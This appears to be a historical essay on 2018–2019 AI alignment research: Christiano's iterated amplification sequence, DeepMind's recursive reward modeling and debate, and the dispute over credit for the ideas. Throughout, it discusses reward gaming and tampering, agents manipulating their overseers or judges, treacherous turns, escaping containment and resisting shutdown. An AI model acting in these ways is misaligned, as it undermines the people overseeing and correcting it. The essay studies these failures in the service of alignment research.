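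One LessWrong user hated the "explicit status stratification" and asked the developers to at least hide it. Another wondered whether forum authors would ignore replies from outside the forum. The developers said they were still working out the best arrangement, and that forum authors had asked for LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. With the internet, they thought a forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Faster review is plausible, since a reader can object to a post within an hour. It is less clear why review would be more comprehensive, because journal editors ask particular people to read a manuscript, while nobody has to read a forum post. At least one early user expected to need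 both the forum and traditional publication. During the beta, they complained that copied equations stayed linked, so that editing one silently changed another, and asked for better tools because parts of their essays would eventually go into "actual papers".

### Three introductions

The forum opened with three sequences, LessWrong's name for series of posts with a set reading order. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, on how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, on whether AI systems could learn what people value. Christiano's sequence was *Iterated Amplification*. The developers planned to publish about one post a day across the three for six to eight weeks. The sequences introduced outsiders to each of the main research programmes without requiring them to search through years of blog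 posts.

Christiano had announced that his sequence would have a new post every two or three days, but the preface appeared on 10 November and he scheduled the last post for 8 February 2019, an average of about one every four days.

Christiano (2018), in *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification*, described amplification as a research programme, not a finished solution, but thought it the most concrete framework anyone had for aligning powerful machine learning systems. He wrote for readers who knew some machine learning and statistics and wanted something more structured than his blog, and he warned them not to expect a big reveal. After the first part, each post was supposed to answer a basic question raised by the earlier ones.

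The finished contents page that Christiano curated has five parts after the preface. The numbers in brackets are comments on the forum itself, about seven years later:

| Part | Posts, in order |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | The Steering Problem (2); Clarifying "AI Alignment" (73); An unaligned benchmark (0); Prosaic AI alignment (6) |
| Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents (2); Approval-directed bootstrapping (0); Humans Consulting HCH (0); Corrigibility (3) |
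| The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification (7); Benign model-free RL (0); Factored Cognition (1); Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts (0); AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification (16) |
| What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment (1); The reward engineering problem (1); Capability amplification (1); Learning with catastrophes (1) |
| Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering (19); Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance (8); Reliability amplification (1); Security amplification (2); Meta-execution (0) |

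Other people wrote two of these, Cotra's summary of the scheme and "Factored Cognition" by Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder. An earlier version of the contents page also listed Alex Zhu's FAQ as a planned appendix, but the final list leaves it out.

### The order of the argument

The sequence starts with a problem and reaches amplification only in the third part. In *The Steering Problem*, Christiano (2018) imagines that engineers can already build black-box machines with every human cognitive ability, which they can use but not look inside. He asks whether they could then write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. His example is a program that runs an academic conference. Nobody can write down everything that makes a conference good, and imitating people or maximising their ratings falls short for the same reasons as in transit planning.

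Christiano calls a program at least as useful as Hugh, the human in many of his examples, if anyone can efficiently turn every project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program instead, without adding much cost or causing new side effects. A reader asked why it wasn't enough for the program to be able to do the job. Christiano answered that a way to use a program doesn't help a person who can't find it.

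*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* then narrows the problem. Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. If the system buys apples because it thinks the person likes them, when the person actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano made the same distinction between motives and competence when he and Dai argued about corrigibility.

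The last post in the first part explains why anyone should work on alignment before advanced AI exists. Christiano argued that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up known methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance of this above 10 per cent. In that case, alignment researchers would learn little that they needed by waiting. Some people at MIRI thought such systems were probably impossible to align. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that if they were right, strong evidence for their view would be worth having early because it might persuade developers to change course.

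The second part goes back to approval-direction and HCH. In his introduction to it, Christiano said these intuitions "may be more important than the scheme itself", though much less formal. The idea of an overseer who improves along with the agent had already outlasted several names and training methods, which supports his view. Later, a reader asked in a comment on the preface whether anyone was still pursuing amplification. Christiano replied that he now thought the trees of subquestions could not outgrow the abilities of the models answering them, much the same limit that obfuscated arguments had revealed in debate. By then he had proposed another training method, imitative generalization, which he said rested on very similar assumptions.

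In the third part, "Benign model-free RL" outlines the general approach. The approach has three components, and Christiano was willing to use any suitable algorithm for each. Reward learning turns a trustworthy overseer's judgement into a reward that can train a weaker agent. Robustness keeps that agent from behaving disastrously in situations its training did not cover. Amplification then supplies the overseer for the next agent. The nine posts in the last two parts discuss possible ways to implement these components. Christiano considered the open problems in the fourth part to be among the most important in AI alignment.

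### Old posts in a new order

Most of this was not new. At least eight of Christiano's posts were older texts:

- **2014:** "The Steering Problem" (shortened from a longer document), "Approval-directed agents" and "Approval-directed bootstrapping"
- **2016:** "Humans Consulting HCH", "Capability amplification", "Security amplification" and "Prosaic AI alignment"
- **April 2018:** "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'"

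Cotra's summary had also been circulating since early 2018. Christiano mainly added the preface, the short introductions to each part, and the order of the posts.

Arranging the posts in a sequence did not remove the inconsistencies between texts from different years. Rafael Harth, who had read much of the sequence twice, did not understand why it included "The Steering Problem". That post is about how to use abilities that somebody has already built, whereas amplification is a way to train a system from the ground up. Pace, one of the forum's developers, replied that it was the first post that made him understand the motivation for Christiano's research, which had confused many people for a long time. Both seem right, since the post explains well why usefulness is hard to specify but predates Christiano's turn to gradient descent.

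Some passages were out of date. "Approval-directed agents", reposted in November 2018, still had a note in which Christiano hoped to publish his ongoing work clearly "by the end of 2016". When readers questioned his definition of alignment, he said he should have updated the post before reposting it, because he and others had since discussed whether the term should also cover ways of containing an AI that is trying to do the wrong thing. "Capability amplification", reposted on 20 January 2019, concluded that capability amplification looked less tractable than the other problems Christiano had outlined, which greatly surprised one reader. Christiano had written that in 2016, two years before the experiments.

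### The paper as one post among 23

The sequence and the paper describe the same loop, and each contains a version of the other's main point. But Christiano and colleagues begin the paper with the missing training signal and spend much of it making the loop work with a neural network. In the sequence, Christiano begins with what it means for a system to be on somebody's side and introduces amplification through his argument by induction. The sequence includes the experiments only as a link, thirteenth in the reading order.

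The outline in "Benign model-free RL" also helps show how much the experiments left for later. They used imitation in place of reward learning and had no robustness component. OpenAI said in its announcement of the paper that it planned to have people provide the training signal in future work. The last nine posts of the sequence include unsolved problems about rare catastrophic failures and attacks on the overseer. These problems make it hard to believe that the main task left was to scale up, as someone who read only the paper might think.

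Leike, who worked on the machine learning side, still found the paper more helpful than most of what Christiano had written. In a LessWrong comment that November, he called it and Cotra's summary the clearest accounts of what Christiano was trying to do, but said he was not sure how they fitted into the overall agenda.

The sequence's post about the paper went up in early January 2019, about eleven weeks after the paper came out and a month after the previous post, "Factored Cognition". It consisted of the title, the abstract and a link. It has no comments on the forum and one on LessWrong, which nobody answered, from a reader who could not reconcile the "tens of thousands" of examples in the paper's text with the much larger numbers on its graphs. The difference is probably that the smaller figure counts calls to the expert, while the graphs count all the questions that the agent trained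 on.

Six of the 23 posts in this sequence have no comments on the forum, and the median post has one, although respondents to the beta survey had predicted about three per post. These totals exclude replies that stayed on LessWrong, where cousin_it and others questioned Christiano about HCH. The more conceptual posts drew many more comments. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" received 73 of the sequence's 147 comments on the forum, and GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative interface to LessWrong, shows 84 for the same post. Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's proposal has 54 comments on LessWrong, and Zhu's FAQ has 74.

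The paper's age and the bare link partly explain the lack of comments, and people may read a paper closely without commenting on it. But members had told the developers that they wanted machine learning research almost as much as theory. They did not comment on the first amplification experiments when the link was posted, but about two days later they began a 16-comment discussion under Christiano's post comparing amplification with AlphaGo Zero.

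## Recursive reward modeling, November 2018, and the question of what was new

On 19 November 2018, nine days after Christiano's sequence began on the AI Alignment Forum, Leike and colleagues posted DeepMind's proposal, recursive reward modeling. It would extend the 2017 method of learning from human preferences to tasks that people cannot judge unaided, by having trained agents help them judge. By the next day, people were discussing the paper on LessWrong, where Wei Dai asked whether Christiano had already proposed the same thing.

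### Agents that help to judge other agents

A reward model learns from the user's feedback and an agent trains on the model's scores, as in 2017, but the feedback can also be demonstrations or examples of a finished result. The user judges only outcomes, so the agent has to work out which of its actions led to them, as a Go program must work out which moves won the game.

Leike and colleagues briefly argue that a suitable reward function exists in principle. They consider every possible history, meaning a complete record of what an agent sees and does, and keep only those without unwanted behaviour such as disabling the off switch. The agent then gets a reward every few steps if its history so far is one of these. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will never do anything unwanted, as long as it can always avoid such behaviour whatever happens around it. They leave open whether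 a neural network could learn such a reward from a practical amount of feedback.

The recursive version repeats the method with more help each time:

1. The user trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂. The user's verdicts train the reward model for A₂.
3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on, with agent A(k−1) always helping to train agent A(k).

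The helper might look up facts, summarise a large amount of data, interpret what happens inside the new agent's network, or solve a small problem that the user has split off. Leike and colleagues had in mind tasks such as writing machine code, running a corporate network, or introducing a gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear only after a delay. They thought training all the agents together might be more practical than training them one after another, and the agents could even be copies of a single network.

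The 2018 paper's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To judge a draft, the user would have to read all of it. The simulated robots in the 2017 work needed about 700 comparisons. If the new agent needed as many, each between two novels that take ten hours to read, the user would spend 14,000 hours reading, or about seven years of full-time work.

Helpers could replace most of that reading. One summarises the plot, and others check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, though few could write a good novel. The user reads the reports on two drafts and says which draft is better. Suppose a character dies in chapter 3 and turns up alive in chapter 20. If the summary mentions both events, the user can mark the draft down, and the writing agent learns to avoid such mistakes. Otherwise,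 the agent has no reason to fix the problem.

The helpers also learn through reward modeling, but a user can hardly judge a summary of a novel without knowing the novel. Another layer of helpers could summarise single chapters, and a person could check each summary by reading the chapter. The example therefore probably needs more layers than it first seems to.

The list of things to check also has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the dialogue is believable, the agent could do anything with the dialogue as long as the other reports stay good. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the proposal leaves out.

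Their second example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. In the conference talk *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) showed what the user might see in that case. The helpers fill in a checklist on whether the paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. Three answers are yes and one is "N/A", and the paper gets a thumbs-up. The user no longer needs to know how to check a proof, but has to trust the helpers' answers.

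Rohin Shah was less optimistic about this scheme than about amplification or debate, writing in the Alignment Newsletter that it seemed "less recursive". In amplification, each subquestion is also a question, so an agent that improves at answering questions also becomes a better helper. In recursive reward modeling, the helper's task can be of a different kind from the main task, as summarising a plot is from writing a novel, and getting better at one may not help much with the other.

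Shah also pointed out that the method needs tasks that finish quickly. An agent that teaches mathematics to children would take days or months to produce a single outcome to judge. Helpers that speed up the reading of a novel would not shorten this wait. Transit systems pose the same problem, and recursive reward modeling avoids it only if the user can judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

### Two assumptions

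The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that an AI system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people manage to learn what others want, and because neural networks already learn concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They acknowledge that networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data and that small, deliberate changes to an input can fool them, but they don't think these weaknesses contradict the assumption.

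The second assumption is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The recursion depends on this because each helper's task has to be simpler than the task of the agent it helps to judge. If judging a novel took as much skill as writing one, the user would need an agent that could already write novels to help judge one.

The paper gives yes-or-no questions as the exception. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will survive a storm and the agent answers "yes", the engineer has nothing to examine. The paper's remedy is to ask the agent for an explanation too.

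That works for an honest explanation that a person can follow, but less well for a long one with a single hidden mistake, like the obfuscated arguments that later became a problem for debate.

Even if both assumptions hold, mistakes could grow from one agent to the next. A summariser that misses some plot holes trains a novelist that leaves them in, and that novelist may later help to judge something else. Suppose the first agent makes mistakes in 1 per cent of its judgements. If each new agent makes 20 per cent more mistakes than its helper, the rate after ten rounds is about 6 per cent, but if each makes 20 per cent fewer, it is about 0.1 per cent. Leike and colleagues did not know which was more realistic. They hoped that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep errors from building up. If errors could be limited, they thought one could argue by induction that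 the whole chain is aligned, as Christiano hoped to do for iterated amplification.

### Five challenges and a frozen reward model

The paper spends more pages on what could go wrong with reward models than on the recursion. It lists five challenges and about ten approaches to them, some of which appear here:

| Challenge | What could go wrong | A possible approach |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | The reward model needs more judgements than anyone can afford | Learn from existing films and prose |
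| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong about situations it has never seen | Have it estimate its own uncertainty and ask the user when in doubt |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a loophole that earns reward | Keep collecting feedback during training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake is too costly to learn from | Block dangerous actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent fails to learn what it rewards | Adapt the reward model to the agent's weak points |

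For the first challenge, Leike and colleagues estimate that people could annotate all 500,000 hours of full-length films on the Internet Movie Database for about $50 million. That assumes ten hours of work per hour of film, at $10 an hour.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" divides reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the video game Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory tamper with its reward by writing itself a higher score. The paper describes existing cases of tampering as somewhat contrived. It treats gaming as the greater concern, calling it "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

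Their evidence comes from an Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who took the best reward model from earlier training, froze it so it could no longer learn, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game plummeted. The reward model had been good enough to train the first agent while people were still correcting it, but the second agent found behaviour that the frozen model wrongly rated highly, and nobody was correcting the model any more.

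As with the Pong agents of 2017, ongoing feedback helps only if the user can see what is going wrong. The recursion is supposed to make hidden failures visible, but the paper doesn't test this experimentally. The Atari result shows how reward models fail, but it doesn't show that helpers would prevent those failures.

A separate reward model at least gives researchers something to inspect. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true scores in nine Atari games and found a close match in some, such as Beamrider and Hero, and a poor one in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Leike and colleagues thought that keeping the reward model separate would make agents easier to trust. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah considered this an open question, and he disliked reward functions because people find them unintuitive. He suspected that if agents could understand instructions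 in ordinary language, he would not want to translate them into a reward.

### Copying how an expert thinks

Leike and colleagues distinguish their method from one they call imitating expert reasoning. Their example of imitating expert reasoning is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. With six million people, two pineapples each and two weeks in storage, the answer is about 460,000. A model that imitates this reasoning learns to break the problem into these three questions and combine the answers. A second model can then learn to give the final number directly.

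In recursive reward modeling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method. A helper might point out that the estimate ignores tinned pineapple, and the user takes this into account when rating the result. People still have to break down the evaluation, but not the task itself.

*Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*, a later issue of the newsletter, calls the first approach "internal supervision" because the training data show how to reach a decision. Recursive reward modeling supervises behaviour from outside. According to the paper, copying an expert's steps should produce a system that people can understand and trust more easily, but the system may not be economically competitive if the expert's reasoning is poor. Dai's translation example also suggests a limit to copying steps, since people can often tell which of two translations is better even when they can't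 break the work into steps.

The distinction matters for the question of who proposed what, because the DeepMind researchers had taken amplification to mean only the first approach.

### Whether Christiano had already proposed it

In the comments on Vika's LessWrong announcement, Dai asked whether the proposal was part of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had already described applying reward modeling recursively. If so, Dai was glad that Christiano's approach would get more resources, which he thought it could use. But he was also disappointed, because DeepMind would then probably not be offering a more promising approach, or even one likely to fail for different reasons.

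Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." When he and his colleagues developed the idea, he wrote, they had understood amplification to be quite different from it. They had taken amplification to mean what they ended up calling imitating expert reasoning, after consulting Christiano and Stuhlmüller. He now understood amplification as a very broad framework, and listed debate, factored cognition, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo as instances of it. "It's not obvious to me what isn't," he added, and passed Dai's question on to Christiano.

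Christiano said that recursive reward modeling fitted his framework, but that as far as he knew DeepMind had arrived at it "mostly independently". He expected developers to train AI systems in roughly this way even if nobody read his work, and noted that AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration had appeared at about the same time as his own ideas. He had introduced the framework mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and said he hadn't done the work that would justify planting a flag. He thought it had probably been naive to expect people to distinguish the two, and hoped he had not made it much harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit the framework.

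Another reader pointed out that DeepMind's blog post mentioned iterated amplification. Dai knew this, and that the paper cited it too, but he wanted to know what was new, since the announcement was titled "New safety research agenda". He wrote that either he was missing something or the DeepMind researchers had not read Christiano's earlier post, and Leike did not say whether they had.

Dai's description best fits the March 2017 post on reward learning, robustness and amplification that Christiano later put in the third part of his sequence. In that post, a person trains a fast agent, A, through a learned reward function, then consults A thousands of times while giving feedback to train a stronger agent, A⁺. This is the same loop as in the DeepMind paper, where A₁ helps to judge A₂. Christiano also suggested merging the series into a single agent that learns and helps evaluate itself at the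 same time, much as Leike and colleagues later suggested training all their agents together.

The two texts differ in what the helper does. Christiano wanted H and A to form a more capable system in general, and at the time he preferred to do this by splitting questions into very small pieces. In the DeepMind paper, the helpers have specific jobs, such as checking grammar, and the user sees whole reports. The DeepMind design is easier to picture and test, but it lacks the protection against dangerous inputs that the small pieces were supposed to provide.

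Christiano's post also covers two matters more fully. The first is cost. Suppose reward learning and robustness slow training by 10 per cent, the agent needs one judgement for every 10,000 times it runs, and each judgement costs as much as 1,000 runs. The total overhead is then

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%,

which Christiano said he would be happy with. Leike and colleagues also wanted aligned agents to cost no more than others, but they did not calculate what the recursion would add.

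The second is a way the merged version can fail. If an agent helps determine its own reward, it can manipulate the reward so that it rewards manipulation, and training may then settle into that state. Christiano suggested that the person should sometimes judge without the agent's help, or with help from an older version of the agent. The DeepMind paper includes interference with the user's feedback under reward tampering, but it doesn't discuss this circular version. The same problem could arise with the paper's own helper agents if they were all copies of one network.

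The loop was therefore not new in November 2018. Christiano had described an overseer who uses an agent's help to rate that agent as early as 2014, and a month before the DeepMind paper, he and his co-authors had suggested combining amplification with a learned reward function. Leike and colleagues themselves called recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, and said that their paper combined existing work into one coherent account. The word "new" came from the title of the forum post. Their paper added a much more detailed treatment of how reward models fail, with experiments that other machine learning researchers could start on at once.

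Whether they reached the loop independently is harder to settle. Leike's account is believable, because the October paper had trained its agent by imitation and many readers thought of amplification that way. But he had worked with Christiano on the 2017 preference paper and commented on early versions of the debate paper, and Christiano gave detailed feedback on the DeepMind paper before it came out. The DeepMind paper also cites Christiano's post "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", which set out the three research areas that he combined in his next post, from March 2017, which seems to be the one Dai meant. "Mostly independently" is probably as precise as anyone could be, because the ideas had passed between so few people.

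### Users who are not safe themselves

Dai's second objection concerned the user. People are known to behave sensibly only in a narrow range of situations. In pursuit of reward, a very capable AI could change its user's surroundings so much that the user's judgement stops being reliable, yet the AI would keep learning from the user's feedback. Dai thought this could count as a form of reward hacking, but the paper's discussion of reward hacking does not mention it. He noted that Christiano's agenda at least tried to deal with part of the problem.

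Leike called the problem "obviously important" and said DeepMind was thinking about it. He wrote that anyone who relies on a person's feedback has to be confident that the person is aligned, or at least that they notice when they are out of their depth and ask for help. But he considered this outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with what he thought was the hardest technical part of the alignment problem, aligning one agent to one user.

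Dai did not think the problem could be separated in this way, and gave an analogy. Suppose the user is an AI whose values give sensible answers in familiar situations, but elsewhere give either "I don't know" or random guesses. Another agent helps this user by maximising those values, and ends up in a situation where the answers are random. The agent is aligned by a simple definition, since it acted on its user's values, but many people would find that unacceptable. Dai concluded that it is hard even to define aligning an agent to a single user without an account of how users can be unsafe.

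He also offered Leike a better defence, which was that nobody yet knew how to align an agent even to a perfectly safe user, so solving that easier problem might provide tools for the full one. But he thought researchers who took this position should say which problems would remain, to avoid making alignment look easier than it is.

Leike and colleagues leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine the preferences of several users, and when an agent should disobey, and they say that success is not guaranteed. None of these limits covers a single user whose judgement fails. In discussing debate, however, they ask whether people can judge accurately if the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to a user who has read only the helpers' reports on a novel.

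## What the papers kept, dropped and turned into experimental questions

By mid-2018, the posts and comment threads had produced a list of things that amplification would need in order to be safe. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists the most important open problems:

- How can designers guarantee that an assistant never fails badly, even in rare situations?
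- How can people extract useful information from the inside of a trained network?
- Can anyone define corrigibility precisely enough to know that an agent has it?
- Can agents combine into a more capable system without introducing harmful behaviour?

Some of these questions appear in passing in the three papers, but almost none of the posts' vocabulary does. The table traces eight ideas from the posts through the text and references of each paper.

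| Idea in the posts | Debate (May) | Amplification (October) | Reward modeling (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Agents "approximately as strong as unrestricted AI" | Training cost only | "Economical" |
| Corrigibility | Absent | Absent | Only in the title of a cited paper |
| Informed oversight | Not named, but debaters could see each other's activations | Absent | Named once, as related work |
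| Security amplification | Not named, but short statements limit attacks on the judge | Absent | Absent |
| Worst-case behaviour | Left to other methods | Absent | "Unacceptable outcomes", one of five challenges |
| HCH | Absent | An "exponentially large team of copies of H" | Absent |
| Argument by induction | Absent | Absent | One conditional sentence |
| Catastrophic risk | A hack that "frees a misaligned agent" | "Systemic crashes" | "Future bottlenecks" to using AI |

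### Competitiveness

The papers kept competitiveness more fully than any other idea from the blog posts. Irving and colleagues wanted safe approaches "to be competitive with unsafe alternatives", and warned that people would be less likely to use debate if it made agents weaker. Leike and colleagues made competitiveness one of their three requirements, for much the same reason as Christiano. If aligned agents cost more or perform worse, people have an incentive to build unaligned ones. Leike and colleagues also expected plain imitation of people to be uncompetitive with other methods, though they thought imitators might be useful as research assistants.

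Irving and colleagues also suggested that if agents trained without safeguards turned out to be stronger but less trustworthy, people could wait for debate or amplification to produce strong agents and still get most of the benefit, "as long as the delay is acceptable". This fits poorly with Christiano's requirement that methods be competitive, which he insisted on because he did not expect people under competitive pressure to wait.

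In October, Christiano and colleagues reported only how much slower their training was than ordinary supervised learning, and how much more computation it took. OpenAI's announcement said the method performed "competitively", but it was compared with a network trained on correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks that matter. In the blog posts, the method had to compete with agents trained on something easy to measure. For a transit system, such an agent might train on passengers' satisfaction and become very good at raising it. The experiments did not include an agent like this.

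### From motives to behaviour

Christiano called a system aligned if it was trying to do what a person wanted, even if it mistakenly bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. Leike and colleagues defined a solution to the alignment problem as a policy that behaves in accordance with the user's intentions, which a system that bought the apples would not meet. This change made alignment easier to study, because researchers could observe a network's behaviour but had no reliable way to determine its motives.

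Leike and colleagues list incentives that an aligned agent should lack, such as incentives to cheat when nobody is watching, to escape containment, or to stop people from switching it off. They expect the correct reward function to remove all of these. This approach is nearly the reverse of corrigibility, which Zhu describes as alignment plus "extreme caution about whether it's aligned". A corrigible agent should remain safe even when its idea of what people want is partly wrong, whereas reward modeling depends on getting that idea accurate enough. Leike and colleagues also suggest that an agent could defer to a person when its reward model is uncertain, which is probably the closest that any of the papers comes to corrigible behaviour. The word "corrigibility" appears only in their references, as the title of a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares and others.

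Christiano and colleagues went furthest in dropping the vocabulary. They refer to "misaligned behavior" once, in the abstract, and don't mention alignment again.

The meaning of informed oversight changed. In the posts, it meant understanding how an agent chose an action, and Zhu described random checks and heavy penalties meant to keep agents honest. If the chance of a check is 1 per cent and a check always exposes deception, the penalty has to be more than 99 times what the agent gains from undetected deception. A penalty that large is easy to set, but nobody knew how to build a check that always exposes deception.

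Leike and colleagues cite informed oversight from a MIRI research agenda and describe it as "building systems that help explain outcomes". In their own scheme, users may give feedback on how an agent reached a result but don't have to, and the researchers expected giving such feedback to be difficult if the network was hard to interpret.

Irving and colleagues proposed a more direct approach, in which each debater could see the other's activations (the numbers its network computes internally) from earlier in the debate. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That seems optimistic, because a debater may not know what the activations mean, although a copy of the same network is better placed to learn this than a person is. A debater that discovered a lie would still have to convince a judge who cannot read the activations. The 2018 experiment did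 not try this approach.

### Attacks and rare failures

None of the papers mentions security amplification. The October procedure limits what the expert sees, but Christiano and colleagues don't mention the danger that something in the problem might corrupt the expert.

Irving and colleagues wrote the most about attacks. Besides manipulation of the judge, they considered an agent that hacks the debate software so that both debaters win forever. They thought an agent learning to manipulate judges might give itself away, perhaps by suddenly winning every debate in which it spoke first. But they admitted this would not catch a "treacherous turn", in which the first successful attack is also the one that sets the agent free.

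"AI safety via debate" describes a tension that it does not resolve. People are safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct an agent that suddenly turns dishonest. But if the agents are safe only because they have always been honest, the system probably could not recover from a large disturbance.

The guarantees in Zhu's list concern failures that may be extremely rare. One example in Zhu's FAQ is a "daemon", a subversive part that training might create inside a new agent. The October experiments could not have detected such a failure, because they measured average accuracy on test questions. Failing on one question in 100,000 lowers that average by only 0.001 percentage points.

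Leike and colleagues gave rare failures much more space. They discussed training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, and formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has some property. By then, researchers had verified networks with over a million parameters. But Leike and colleagues also set a lower standard than Christiano's. They considered complete trust impossible and unnecessary, and aimed only to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. A system could meet that standard and still fail disastrously, especially if it was more powerful than the system it replaced.

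Leike and colleagues cite Arbital's page on daemons when discussing a different danger, that an agent might have an incentive to create other agents that are not aligned. In Zhu's account, the training process creates the subversive part. A correct reward function might discourage an agent from building dangerous helpers but not necessarily stop training from producing a daemon. A daemon would fit better under what they call the reward-result gap, where an agent seems to pursue something other than its reward, though most of the causes they list there are ordinary training failures, such as too little exploration.

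### The tree without its name

HCH appears in only one sentence of the October paper. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the trained agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. For the highest powers in the permutation task, that team has 31 members, because each question leads to two more over five levels (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Christiano and colleagues do not ask what an unlimited team could never do, although exploring that question was one of the main uses of HCH in the posts.

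Rohin Shah reintroduced the tree when he summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter. He began with "a huge tree of humans" who pass subquestions down to one another, and presented the training procedure as an efficient substitute for it.

Leike and colleagues use a company as their analogy instead of a tree. Each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. The user can step in anywhere, by teaching employees their jobs, teaching managers how to evaluate, or giving instructions to the chief executive. If every employee is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could evaluate. The analogy deals only with competence, and doesn't address whether the good intentions of the parts carry over to the whole, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about.

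Christiano's main reason for hoping the loop would be safe was the argument by induction. Both OpenAI papers omit it, but Leike and colleagues include a version of it.

### Why the work mattered

The posts were blunter about the danger than the papers were. Zhu wrote that the most pressing problem was how to stop a race to build artificial general intelligence from "killing us all". In one of Zhu's scenarios, two countries in an arms race both use Christiano's methods, and their AI systems stay under control and help them negotiate a treaty.

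None of the papers mentions human extinction. Christiano and colleagues warn of "systemic crashes" if AI systems pursue flawed proxies at large scale, and cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for wider concerns about powerful AI. Irving and colleagues also cite Bostrom. Leike and colleagues give milder examples, including an email that an assistant should never write and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. They end by suggesting that alignment research could help people address problems before they limit the real-world use of machine learning.

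This gave researchers a reason to work on alignment whatever they thought about superintelligence. It also made failures sound local and recoverable, which made it harder to see why anyone would insist on worst-case guarantees.

### Which blog posts the papers cite

The October paper's reference list has 24 entries, including one duplicate. None is a blog post by Christiano. The only blog post is "Faulty reward functions in the wild", which Amodei and Jack Clark wrote for OpenAI in 2016 and which all three papers cite.

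Irving and colleagues use more informal sources. They cite Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiment, a blog post about science literacy, and an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab* about competitive debating. They do not cite any of Christiano's posts either. For amplification, they cite the October paper. They must have added that citation in a revision, since the debate paper first came out in May.

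Leike and colleagues cite a LessWrong post by Scott Garrabrant, Ought's web page on factored cognition, and Alex Irpan's blog post "Deep reinforcement learning doesn't work yet". They also cite Christiano's "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", but only in a list of earlier works that define or classify safety problems. When they discuss amplification, they cite the October paper.

All three papers cite at least one blog, so a rule against citing blogs cannot explain the gap. Perhaps Christiano, who co-wrote both OpenAI papers, saw no need to cite himself. Only the November paper gives readers a way to find the posts, through the links in "Directions and desiderata". None of the three cites Dai's objections or Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

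### Arguments that became measurements

The papers advanced several long arguments by suggesting what to measure. One of these arguments was about how far people can split up intellectual work. Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing the amplified system with a single copy of the agent, and they plotted this comparison for the permutation task. The amplified system was always more accurate than the agent on equally hard questions, but its accuracy was slightly lower than the agent's accuracy on questions one level easier. A similar plot for people working on real questions would show where splitting stops helping.

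They could also judge the stability of training, by watching whether accuracy kept rising as the targets changed.

To measure whether honesty wins, Irving and colleagues used the rate at which an honest agent beats a liar. If an honest agent beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy even for debaters who can choose whether to lie. Irving and colleagues also suggested asking judges for their opinion after each statement, and counting the debate as a failure if those opinions still swing back and forth at the end.

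*AI safety via debate* acknowledges that one kind of failure would be only partly visible. If agents keep pleading ignorance, everyone can see that debate is useless. But if an agent answers confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent cannot show this, nobody will know that debate has failed.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposed testing human judges on questions where people tend to be biased when they answer alone, to see whether debates of two or three steps reduce the bias. Researchers could do this with human debaters, without waiting for AI systems that can hold a conversation.

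Leike and colleagues called their programme "shovel-ready". A researcher can take a video game, hide the score from the agent, and use that score both to simulate a user's feedback and to measure how accurate the learned reward is. This works for ordinary reward modeling, but their list of projects includes no specific test of the recursion.

### What no experiment addressed

Nobody tested whether alignment survives amplification and distillation. Zhu gives an example of how amplification could lose it. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does this by counting each view three times. This could not happen in the October experiments, because the researchers had written splitting rules that gave correct answers whenever the answers to the parts were correct.

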